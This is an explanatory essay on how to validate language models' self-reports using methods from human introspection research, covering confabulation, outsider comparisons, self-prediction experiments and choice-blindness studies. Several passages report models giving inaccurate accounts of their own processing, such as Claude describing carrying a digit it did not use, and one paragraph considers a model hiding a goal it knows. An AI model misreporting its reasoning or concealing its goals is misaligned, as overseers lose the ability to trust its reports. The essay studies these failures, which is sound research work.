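# Validating AI self-reports with methods from the study of human introspection

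## What self-reports claim and how they fail

A self-report is a statement that a person or a machine makes about its own states, reasons, goals or dispositions. Examples include "I'm hungry", "I chose the blue one because it was cheaper" and "I try to be honest". Psychologists have long relied on such statements and argued about how far to trust them. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce them too. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that these reports would be a powerful tool for assessing a model's behaviour and safety if they were reliable. But a fluent report can be entirely false, and its wording may give no sign of it.

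Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a self-report that did not match the computation researchers traced inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. The trace showed two paths instead. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, and nothing in the trace looked like carrying a 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, notes that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it could have missed a carrying step, though the model had no obvious need for one.

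A schoolchild who has solved 45 − 29 might say that she took 9 from 15, which left 6, and then 2 from 3, which left 1. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) collected reports of this column-by-column method from Italian third- and fifth-graders in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*. The child's statement has the same form as the model's. The fact that she learned the method at school is no reason to believe her, because the model had also learned how to explain a sum, in its case from text that people wrote.

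A better reason to trust such reports would be an independent measurement that varies with what people say. Grabner and De Smedt (2012), in *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, describe an earlier study of theirs that used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Adults solved additions and subtractions and said after each one whether they had remembered the answer or calculated it. Activity in the theta band, at about 3 to 6 cycles a second, was stronger when they said they had remembered. This wasn't only because answers to large problems are harder to remember, since the same difference appeared among the large problems alone. Similarly, Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, found that adults' reported strategies predicted their performance better than objective features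 of the problems did.

This supports the reports on the coarse question of whether the person worked out the answer. On finer questions, people may do no better than Claude did. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the view that adults who seem to remember 2 + 3 actually count, very fast and unconsciously. Their evidence is that when people add 1 to another number, solution times rise by about 28 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in that number up to 4, and by only about 7 milliseconds beyond 4. Other researchers dispute this interpretation and hold that adults remember the answers. Brain studies that sort problems by self-report cannot settle this, as *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* points out, because people will say "I just knew it" whether they remembered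 the answer or counted unconsciously.

### Accuracy, grounding and confabulation

A report is accurate when it matches the state or behaviour it describes. It is grounded when that state causes it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires both before crediting a model with awareness of its own states, and gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model", a design most current language models share. But it learned to say this from its developers' training, not by inspecting its own architecture. The same training text would presumably have led a network of another design to produce the same sentence, which would then have been false. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits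 Morris and Plunkett with the general worry that a model can be right about an internal state even when its report does not depend on that state.

Some reports are false but grounded, which is less of a problem in practice. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is always wrong, but its reading depends on the weight, so anyone who knows the offset can correct for it. A true but ungrounded report has no error to correct, and it doesn't indicate when the facts change.

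Confabulation is a sincere or fluent account of oneself that does not come from access to the facts it describes. Clinicians use the word for the invented memories of some patients with amnesia, but it also has an everyday sense. Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* describes how people who do not know the real cause of a choice tend to give an articulate, plausible explanation rather than say "I don't know", partly because it supports their sense of themselves as competent agents. A confabulation need not be false. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that an invented memory can happen to match what occurred, so one correct statement is weak evidence that the speaker had access to the facts.

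In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that during revision it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Some of the other steps can be read more charitably. For example, the model did in a sense choose a rhyme scheme, since the rhymes in its opening lines helped to cause the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless judge the account to be an imitation of how human writers talk about their work. That seems right, because nothing connects the six steps to what the network computed.

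Unlike a confabulator, a liar knows the fact but states something else, so pressure or a change of incentives may bring the fact out. Questioning a confabulator further is likely to produce only more confabulation. Someone who makes an honest error did consult the relevant state but misread it. A truth learned by rote depends on someone else's access to the fact. For example, a person knows her blood group because a laboratory tested it, and a model calls itself a transformer because its developers knew what they had built. Conversation alone will not separate these cases, since all of them can produce the same sentence.

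### Three things a report can be about

Some reports describe what is in mind now, as when a person says she is picturing a red door or a model writes that it notices a thought about bread. To check such a report, researchers have to record the state while it lasts, or change it and see whether the report changes to match.

Other reports name the cause of a past decision, such as "I carried the 1" or "I hired her for her experience". Testing such a report means removing the supposed cause, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. A recording of the moment of choice would not be enough, because a consideration can be present and have no effect. Delay makes these reports harder to get right, because by the time anyone asks, a person may have only a memory of deciding, and a model may have only the text of its earlier answer.

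A report can also describe a standing goal or disposition, such as "I'm careful with money" or "my aim is to be helpful". Because these extend over time, the evidence has to come from conduct across many situations, preferably including some in which the reporter gains nothing by looking good, or from knowledge of how the disposition formed. People often learn about their own dispositions as others do, by noticing what they keep doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) accordingly reserves the word "introspection" for knowledge of current or very recent states. *Internal experience machines*, a 2026 reading list by the philosopher Robert Long, notes that some researchers similarly prefer to call a model's knowledge of its own behaviour "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge". A model could therefore report a goal correctly and usefully without introspecting.

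### How language models work, in brief

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers between input and output, each of which takes in a long list of numbers for every token and passes on an altered list. These numbers, called activations, are what researchers usually mean by a model's internal state.

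The activations are meaningless to a human reader, so researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations. The first probes were complicated enough that they might have computed the board themselves, but later researchers found that simpler probes worked if they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The researchers then edited the board found in the activations, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This showed that the model was using the board information, whereas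 a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

Models get their abilities from training on very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to give a model a new habit. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. Like the final answer, it consists of tokens the model generates and is not a direct record of the model's activations.

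All this allows experiments that no psychologist could run on a person. Researchers can record every activation during a reply. They can rerun the model from the same state with one word of the question changed, whereas a human subject would remember the first time. They can copy the model and question only one copy about its reasons, to see whether the question itself changes anything. They can plant a preference by fine-tuning, so that they know the right answer before they ask. They can also change activations partway through a computation. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude's activations represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line that would end with it. When the researchers subtracted the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Neuroscientists can alter brain activity with electrical or magnetic stimulation, but they cannot target a single planned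 word in this way. Even a complete recording is hard to interpret, though. In 2025 the Anthropic team needed a few hours of human effort to make sense of the trace for a prompt of only tens of words.

In other respects, models are harder to study than people. Their training text is full of human self-description, so a model can produce a convincing account of thoughts and feelings whether or not the account matches anything inside it. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses this difficulty, usually called the gaming problem. Passing a test that relies on what a system says is no longer good evidence when the system learned from people who would pass it. Developers also train models in how to speak about themselves, so a confident denial of thoughts and feelings is as hard to interpret as a confident claim to have them.

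It is not obvious who is making a self-report. Comșa and Shanahan note that any model given the transcript of another model's conversation will continue it as if it had been the speaker. Zakharova concludes from this sort of discontinuity that a language model has no lasting subject that could introspect. Whether or not that argument holds, if a model explains another model's answer as readily as its own, the explanation probably did not come from any trace of its own computation.

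### What counts as introspection

Philosophers have no agreed definition of introspection in people, and researchers have none for models. Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately undemanding definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's account of writing the elephant poem fails this test. Their example of a report that passes is about temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. People have no such setting, so the training text contains no human self-reports about it for the model to imitate.

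When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the answer through the sentence. They present these exchanges as illustrations and note that the model's answers were not always right.

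They also worded the definition to avoid implying consciousness, and Lindsey likewise leaves subjective experience aside. No current check on self-reports, whether used on people or models, settles whether a model is conscious. Such checks can show that a report depends on a state, but that doesn't establish consciousness, since a fuel gauge's reading also depends on the level in the tank.

Song and colleagues consider the causal definition too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can say correctly whether she has a fever, and her body heat caused the answer, but she has only read an instrument that anyone in the room could read. They also doubt that models' reports of their sampling temperature are well grounded. In their trials, four models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence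 and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting.

Song and colleagues also require privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. A hungry person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while others must rely on her face, her words or some physiological measurement. For models, Song and colleagues allow the process behind a report to make mistakes, but it must be more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

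Other researchers set stricter criteria. Lindsey excludes any report that a model could have inferred by reading its own earlier output, which rules out the temperature case. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that privileged access is necessary but insufficient. They also require second-order representation, a state that represents another of the system's own states as such. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection, and looks for evidence in the mechanism.

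How much to demand of a self-report depends on what it is for. A model that reads its own text and flags something odd gives its developers a useful warning, even without privileged access. But the developers could have got the same warning by giving the text to a second model. To show that the self-report adds something, they would need evidence that the second model does worse.

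## Comparing the reporter with an outside observer

Psychologists compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses decades before anyone did the same with models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked whether people can say what influenced their own judgments and choices. In some of their experiments, outsiders asked to guess from only a short description of the situation gave much the same answers as the people who had been through it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but said that no research programme had continued the work.

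### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

The clothing experiment, probably the most famous in the article, had no observer group. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers asked passers-by to pick the best-quality item from a row of four. In one version, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured items further to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. They found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence the choices with smells.

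Their word experiment did include observers. First, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they answered questions such as "name a detergent", where the pair was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Together, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the cues, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the cue had actually affected, as estimated from a comparison group.

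Observers who read a description of this experiment judged how likely each cue was to affect each answer. Their judgments correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the judgments and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects.

Nisbett and Wilson give fuller figures for an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers measured a fact's true effect as the difference in average rating between readers who were given it and readers who were not. Observers saw no file and answered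 general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the true effects, and on the other three ratings they did about as badly as the readers.

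### From a tie to a shared theory

Nisbett and Wilson argue that if people had privileged access to the causes of their judgments, they should describe those causes better than strangers do. Strangers did equally well and made the same mistakes, so whatever they used is enough to explain people's reports about themselves. Both groups had beliefs, mostly learned from their culture, about what kinds of things cause what. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party considers why people enjoy parties, checks that the people he dislikes most weren't there, and replies that he liked the people.

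This also explains why the readers were right about intelligence. Everyone knows that good grades are supposed to make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer who has a general description. By that standard, even a correlation of 0.94 does not count as evidence of awareness.

The inference is weaker for intelligence than for liking. Two people can reach the same true answer by different routes, so a reader might have remembered being impressed by the grades while an observer relied on common sense. Shared errors are stronger evidence that readers lacked access to the real causes, because such access would not produce the same mistakes as a stereotype. But when both groups do badly, a tie shows only that people lacked access in those cases. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations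 in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. We therefore cannot infer from the results how often everyday explanations are wrong.

Averaging can also hide what individual readers know about their own reactions. Suppose the car accident made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and an observer who guessed "no effect" would look as well informed as the readers. The design could not have revealed the readers' individual knowledge, since each woman read only one version of the file. Each correlation also rests on only five points, one per fact. If we treat the five facts as a sample, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91.

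*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between observers' and subjects' answers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own cognitive processes. It also argues that the data are unconvincing once we account for demand characteristics, the cues participants use to infer what the experimenter expects.

Nisbett and Wilson claimed less than their article's reputation suggests. They accept that people know their own history, sensations and focus of attention, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They also say that their studies cannot show what people would report if they were interrupted mid-process or told in advance to attend to their thinking.

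### Measuring one person's reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) avoided the averaging problem by having each person make enough choices to reveal their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The researchers estimated the actual weights and shortcuts by fitting models to the choices. Only 40% of participants weighed up all the attributes. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone does, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own reasons.

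For each person, the researchers correlated the reported weights with the estimated ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when people who used only one attribute were excluded. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

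The researchers then showed each of 421 observers all of one participant's choices and asked for the same report. These observers knew far more than the 1977 observers did, and they earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants did not. The participants still described themselves better, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also better at naming their shortcuts, though by a smaller margin.

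This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that a well-informed stranger does not, but it does not refute the stockings experiment. The attributes were listed on the screen, and the researchers had told participants at the start to attend to how they chose. Someone who decides to take the quieter home knows her plan, and Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people can know such plans. Nobody tested whether participants would notice if they also favoured the home on the right.

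People might also have theories about themselves that strangers lack. For example, someone from Manhattan may assume that she cares little about space. Morris and colleagues found that observers who resembled their participants demographically did no better, but personal theories may not depend on age, race or gender. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* likewise notes that it is difficult to rule out inference completely as the source of an accurate report.

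### Models that predict themselves

With language models, researchers can give the outsider thousands of examples of the reporter's behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. A model might see the start of a sentence and have to predict the second character of its continuation, or see a business decision and have to predict whether it would take the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers checked these predictions by asking the same model the question directly. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the whole answer could ignore the part about itself and simply answer the question. The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning.

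Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted the first model on new kinds of task. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Greater ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More examples would not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

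In a further experiment relevant to grounding, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Its self-predictions then partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior had limits. When they predicted properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama scored 74.5% at predicting whether it would give in to a hint or to the question "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting the same about Llama. Training in self-prediction also did not improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

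Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, computing the answer it would give and then reading off the second character, as someone might find out whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. Singh and colleagues accept that this counts as privileged access but not as second-order representation, because the model could do it without representing any of its states as its own. Lindsey similarly reads the results as showing that a model has special access to the abstractions it has learned, but not that it is explicitly aware of its own processing. Binder and colleagues also raise the practical objection that anyone who can run the model on the question gets the true answer and doesn't need the prediction.

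### Outsiders that resemble the reporter

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a problem for Binder's test. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and this similarity alone could explain why each model predicts itself better than the other does. In the same way, an identical twin might predict someone's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to that person's mind. Song and colleagues therefore ask whether a model describes itself better than a nearly identical model describes it.

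One study tested 21 openly available models on grammar, without fine-tuning them. Given the sentences "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", a model's direct preference is log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), where P is the probability the model gives to that string of words. Its stated preference is measured by asking it which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match another model's, even when the two models differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

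Models judged grammar well both in their statements and in the probabilities they assigned, but the preferences measured these two ways correlated only weakly, at no more than 0.25 even within one model. A model's statements tracked another model's probabilities better the more alike the two were, and they tracked its own no better than this similarity would explain. The same was true when models had to choose the likelier next word, including in random word sequences where neither word was right.

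Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that other settings might give a positive one. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) makes the same point and offers an explanation in case the result is correct. When a model judges a sentence, it may use explicit facts about grammar, like the steps of a bread recipe, instead of the knowledge it uses to write. If so, the models were answering from the wrong source, and the result provides little evidence about states that they do use when answering.

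Controlling for similarity is good at exposing a false advantage for the reporter, but it can also hide a real one. A perfect copy of a model could report on its own states and be right about the original's, so the two would score the same even if both were introspecting. A near-copy weakens the test in the same way.

Song and colleagues also compared self-reports with outsiders' reports in their later work on temperature. Models judged whether a sentence was generated at a high or low temperature, either just after writing it or when shown a sentence by the same or a different model. Self-reports were no more accurate than judgments by other models, and neither beat chance. Both groups also did badly in most of the ties in the 1977 article.

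Song and colleagues' standard allows the outside observer as much computation as the self-report used. Binder's result is hard to classify under this standard, because running the model once on the original question takes about as much computation as asking it for a prediction. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as evidence of privileged access.

### Outsiders that see only the question

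The outside observer can also be much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model seemed to report its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups by a pattern in the model's activations, then showed the model examples with their group labels. The model then labelled new sentences better than chance, as if it could detect which pattern each one produced.

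Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same examples, giving them only the fixed numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. These classifiers matched or beat the model, which suggests that the labels could be worked out from the sentences even though they came from activations.

In another check, the researchers took a probe trained to detect ethical violations and retrained it on shuffled labels, so that it picked out an arbitrary pattern with no link to meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always naming the more common label. This suggests that the models had been relying on meaning. But this is a hard test, since people presumably couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either.

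The same control undermined a study of conflicting beliefs, in which a model had learned that Paris is the capital of France but was given text suggesting Rome. The model had to rate the strength of its stored belief on a three-level scale. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting text, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple facts such as how common the names are.

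### What a margin shows

Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 of 100 of its own choices between two options. If it picks the same option 70 times, anyone who always names that option also scores 70, so the model's score means little. If the choices split evenly, guessing would score about 50, so a score of 70 shows that the model's predictions carry information about its choices, wherever that information comes from.

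If an outsider also gets 70 out of 100 right, the estimated margin is zero. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly −13 to +13. The test was therefore too small to exclude a useful advantage for the self-report. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 650 choices. Even an exact tie would not show that the model lacks access, since the outsider might work out by inference what the model knows directly.

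If the outsider gets 55, the margin is 15 points, with a range of about 2 to 28. The model probably has some advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

These figures treat the two scores as independent. When both parties predict the same 100 choices, the range depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong. If the model alone is right on 20 choices and the outsider alone on 5, the range narrows to about 6 to 24. If the counts are 45 and 30, the margin is still 15, but the range includes zero.

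Even a reliable 15-point margin would not show why the reporter did better. The outsider may have seen too few examples, be less capable, or simply be a different kind of network. The margin becomes more informative as the outsider gets better, so Morris's observers, who saw all 100 choices, are more convincing than Nisbett's, who had a sentence or two.

### Goals and reasons

A good outside observer of a model's goals and other dispositions has a record of the model's past behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave on a range of evaluations. When the models saw only an abstract description of an evaluation, their predictions correlated 0.04 with their actual behavior. When they could also read the record of their own past behavior, the correlation rose to 0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record and reached 0.28, and the 95%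 interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.19. On this evidence, developers who want to know how a model tends to behave would do better to give its record to another model than to ask the model itself.

A model's report of its own goal would be most valuable where there is no record of relevant behavior, such as in a situation nobody has tried, because an outside observer would have little evidence to use. But researchers cannot score the model or the observer until they create the situation or train a known preference into the model, as Plunkett and colleagues have done. A model that knows its goal and hides it would also score worse than an honest observer, so a low score does not show whether the model doesn't know its goal or is hiding it.

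The evidence conflicts on whether models can explain their own answers better than outside observers can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict its further behaviour. In every model family, the model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the models could draw on written reasoning that the outsiders had not seen, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which writes none. However, the outsiders all came from other families, so their explanations may have helped less because they were less similar to the model they were explaining.

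Two other studies found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model predicted changes in its own answers no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain their own and each other's behaviour, and found that success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whose behaviour it was explaining.

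Any competent outsider would probably guess many of a model's reasons, and on those the model and the outsider will almost certainly tie. The comparison is more informative when the obvious explanation is wrong, as it was for the stockings. An experimenter could find cases where one model's answer depends on something odd, such as the order of the options, but similar models' answers do not. If that model reported the influence when it was present, denied it when it was absent, and did both better than an outsider who had read its earlier answers, a shared theory of how models behave could not explain the difference.

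## Swapped choices and the guided interview

Comparing people with outside observers shows how well they describe themselves, but not what they base those descriptions on. Someone explaining a choice can usually draw on her memory of choosing and on the chosen object, which is often in front of her. An explanation based on either will usually sound right. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues used a card trick to separate these two sources.

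In the experiment, 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them what was supposed to be the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, which participants knew would sometimes happen. In three of those six cases, the experimenter used a second card to hand them the face they had rejected.

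Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Detections revealed later brought the total to 26%. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, explain that people who had caught one swap became suspicious and caught more. Excluding the trials after each person's first detection lowers the total to about 20%. Whether the two faces looked alike made no significant difference, but the time allowed for choosing did. With the same trials excluded, people with unlimited time caught 28% of the swaps, and people with two or five seconds caught about 17%.

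In the other cases, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues call this failure choice blindness. In a second experiment, with 80 people, one participant explained that the woman looked very kind and resembled a good friend, even though that participant had picked the other face.

Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, all from the second experiment. They had expected huge differences, since a person defending a face she had rejected ought to hesitate more, give fewer details or show less warmth. They counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and used software to compare meanings. Almost all of these measures were the same for swapped and real choices. In the longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more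 positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%) for faces they had really chosen. But neither difference appeared in the 2005 data, and neither would be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The word counts were sensitive enough to reveal more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

Comparing explanations of real and swapped choices can't establish that people invent their reasons for real choices too. The researchers had to leave out the swaps that people detected, so the explanations of real choices included some from people who would have noticed a swap, while the explanations of swapped choices did not. The same explanation can also be accurate for a real choice and invented for a swapped one. Someone who picks a face for its eyes gives his real reason when he says "she has lovely eyes." If the experimenter hands him the wrong photograph and he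 says the same about it, he got that reason from the photograph.

### What remains of the original choice

A person who misses a swap may have changed her mind. She may accept the photograph, come to like it and correctly explain why she likes it now, without realising that she preferred the other face a few seconds ago. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accepted swaps affect later choices, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites the result as evidence that they do. If her preference changed in this way, her explanation would be accurate about what she likes now but wrong about her earlier decision, and the experiment would have partly created the preference it was meant to test.

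The original decision may also keep some influence on the report. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider's *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) studied how misleading cues and the internal evidence behind a decision each shape what people report, using a brain-computer interface, which picks up signals from the brain. People confabulated with high confidence when the internal evidence was weak. This suggests that misleading cues most easily determine a report when there was little evidence behind the decision. It also makes a speaker's confidence a poor guide to whether her report is grounded.

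Wu found a more direct trace. Developers often train models on human judgments of which of two AI replies is better, and Wu tried the swap on 50 people doing this task online. Each compared 20 pairs. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify the choice. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. In another 34.5%, they didn't object, but their justification matched the reply they had originally chosen. One person praised further details about what Columbus wanted to do, though only the original reply contained them. Only 21% of the justifications matched the substituted reply, and 35.5% were too vague to assign to either.

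Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, people who miss a swap haven't necessarily invented their reasons. Someone who writes down her reasons from memory, barely glancing at the page, can miss the swap even if those reasons are grounded. Others may notice the swap and keep quiet. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

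### Asking how, never why

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the usual practice of handing people a photograph and asking why they chose it. People asked this way tend to look at the photograph and justify the choice. In some trials, the researchers therefore used an elicitation interview, in which an interviewer guides a person back to one past episode and asks how it unfolded. The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the technique, and many researchers now call it the micro-phenomenological interview.

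The card stays face down throughout. The interviewer asks the person to return to the moment when she saw the two faces, hear the question again and see the photographs as she saw them then. A gaze that drifts into empty space, slower speech and concrete details suggest that she is reliving the episode and not theorising about it. The interviewer then asks about particular moments without suggesting what was in them, such as what happened when she saw the pictures, what happened next and how she knew she had decided. If she starts to talk about the kind of face she generally likes, the interviewer brings her back to this one choice. The interviewer asks "how" and never "why", because asking why prompts justifications and general beliefs, while asking how keeps her attention on what she did.

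One participant took two seconds to choose and then spent seventeen and a half minutes describing the choice. He recalled noticing black hair against white skin, then the eyes, then the shape of the jaw. The interviewer asked whether he had looked at the hair and the forehead together or one after the other, and he said together.

Thirty students with no training in the technique took part. Each faced three swaps, one followed by the interview and two followed by the usual request to look at the photograph and explain the choice. With the interview, participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%). Without it, they detected 16 of 48 (33%), much as in the Swedish experiments. The article gives slightly different totals in different places, but the gap is too large for this to matter. The 80% and 33% include swaps that participants mentioned only later, in some cases after the experimenters had revealed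 the trick. The rates for immediate detection alone were 32% with the interview and 10% without.

### Remembering the face or the reason

The interview helped people retrieve something that the usual question did not. But it may have only strengthened their memory of the face they chose, which would show little about whether they knew their reasons for choosing it.

Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the participants had not memorised these faces any better when choosing, because they didn't know which choices would lead to an interview and spent no longer on those choices. The delay should also have made detection harder, since the photograph stayed hidden for 17 to 45 minutes instead of about two seconds. The researchers conclude that the interview triggered an act of recall, and infer that the descriptions of choosing from the same interviews also rested on reliable memories.

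That last inference is the weak one. The interviewer repeatedly asked participants to picture the faces, and even to say how large the faces appeared. Such rehearsal can preserve a memory over a long delay, and it gives the participant a detailed description to compare with the card. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes talking about black hair will probably notice if the card shows a blonde, whether or not hair influenced the choice.

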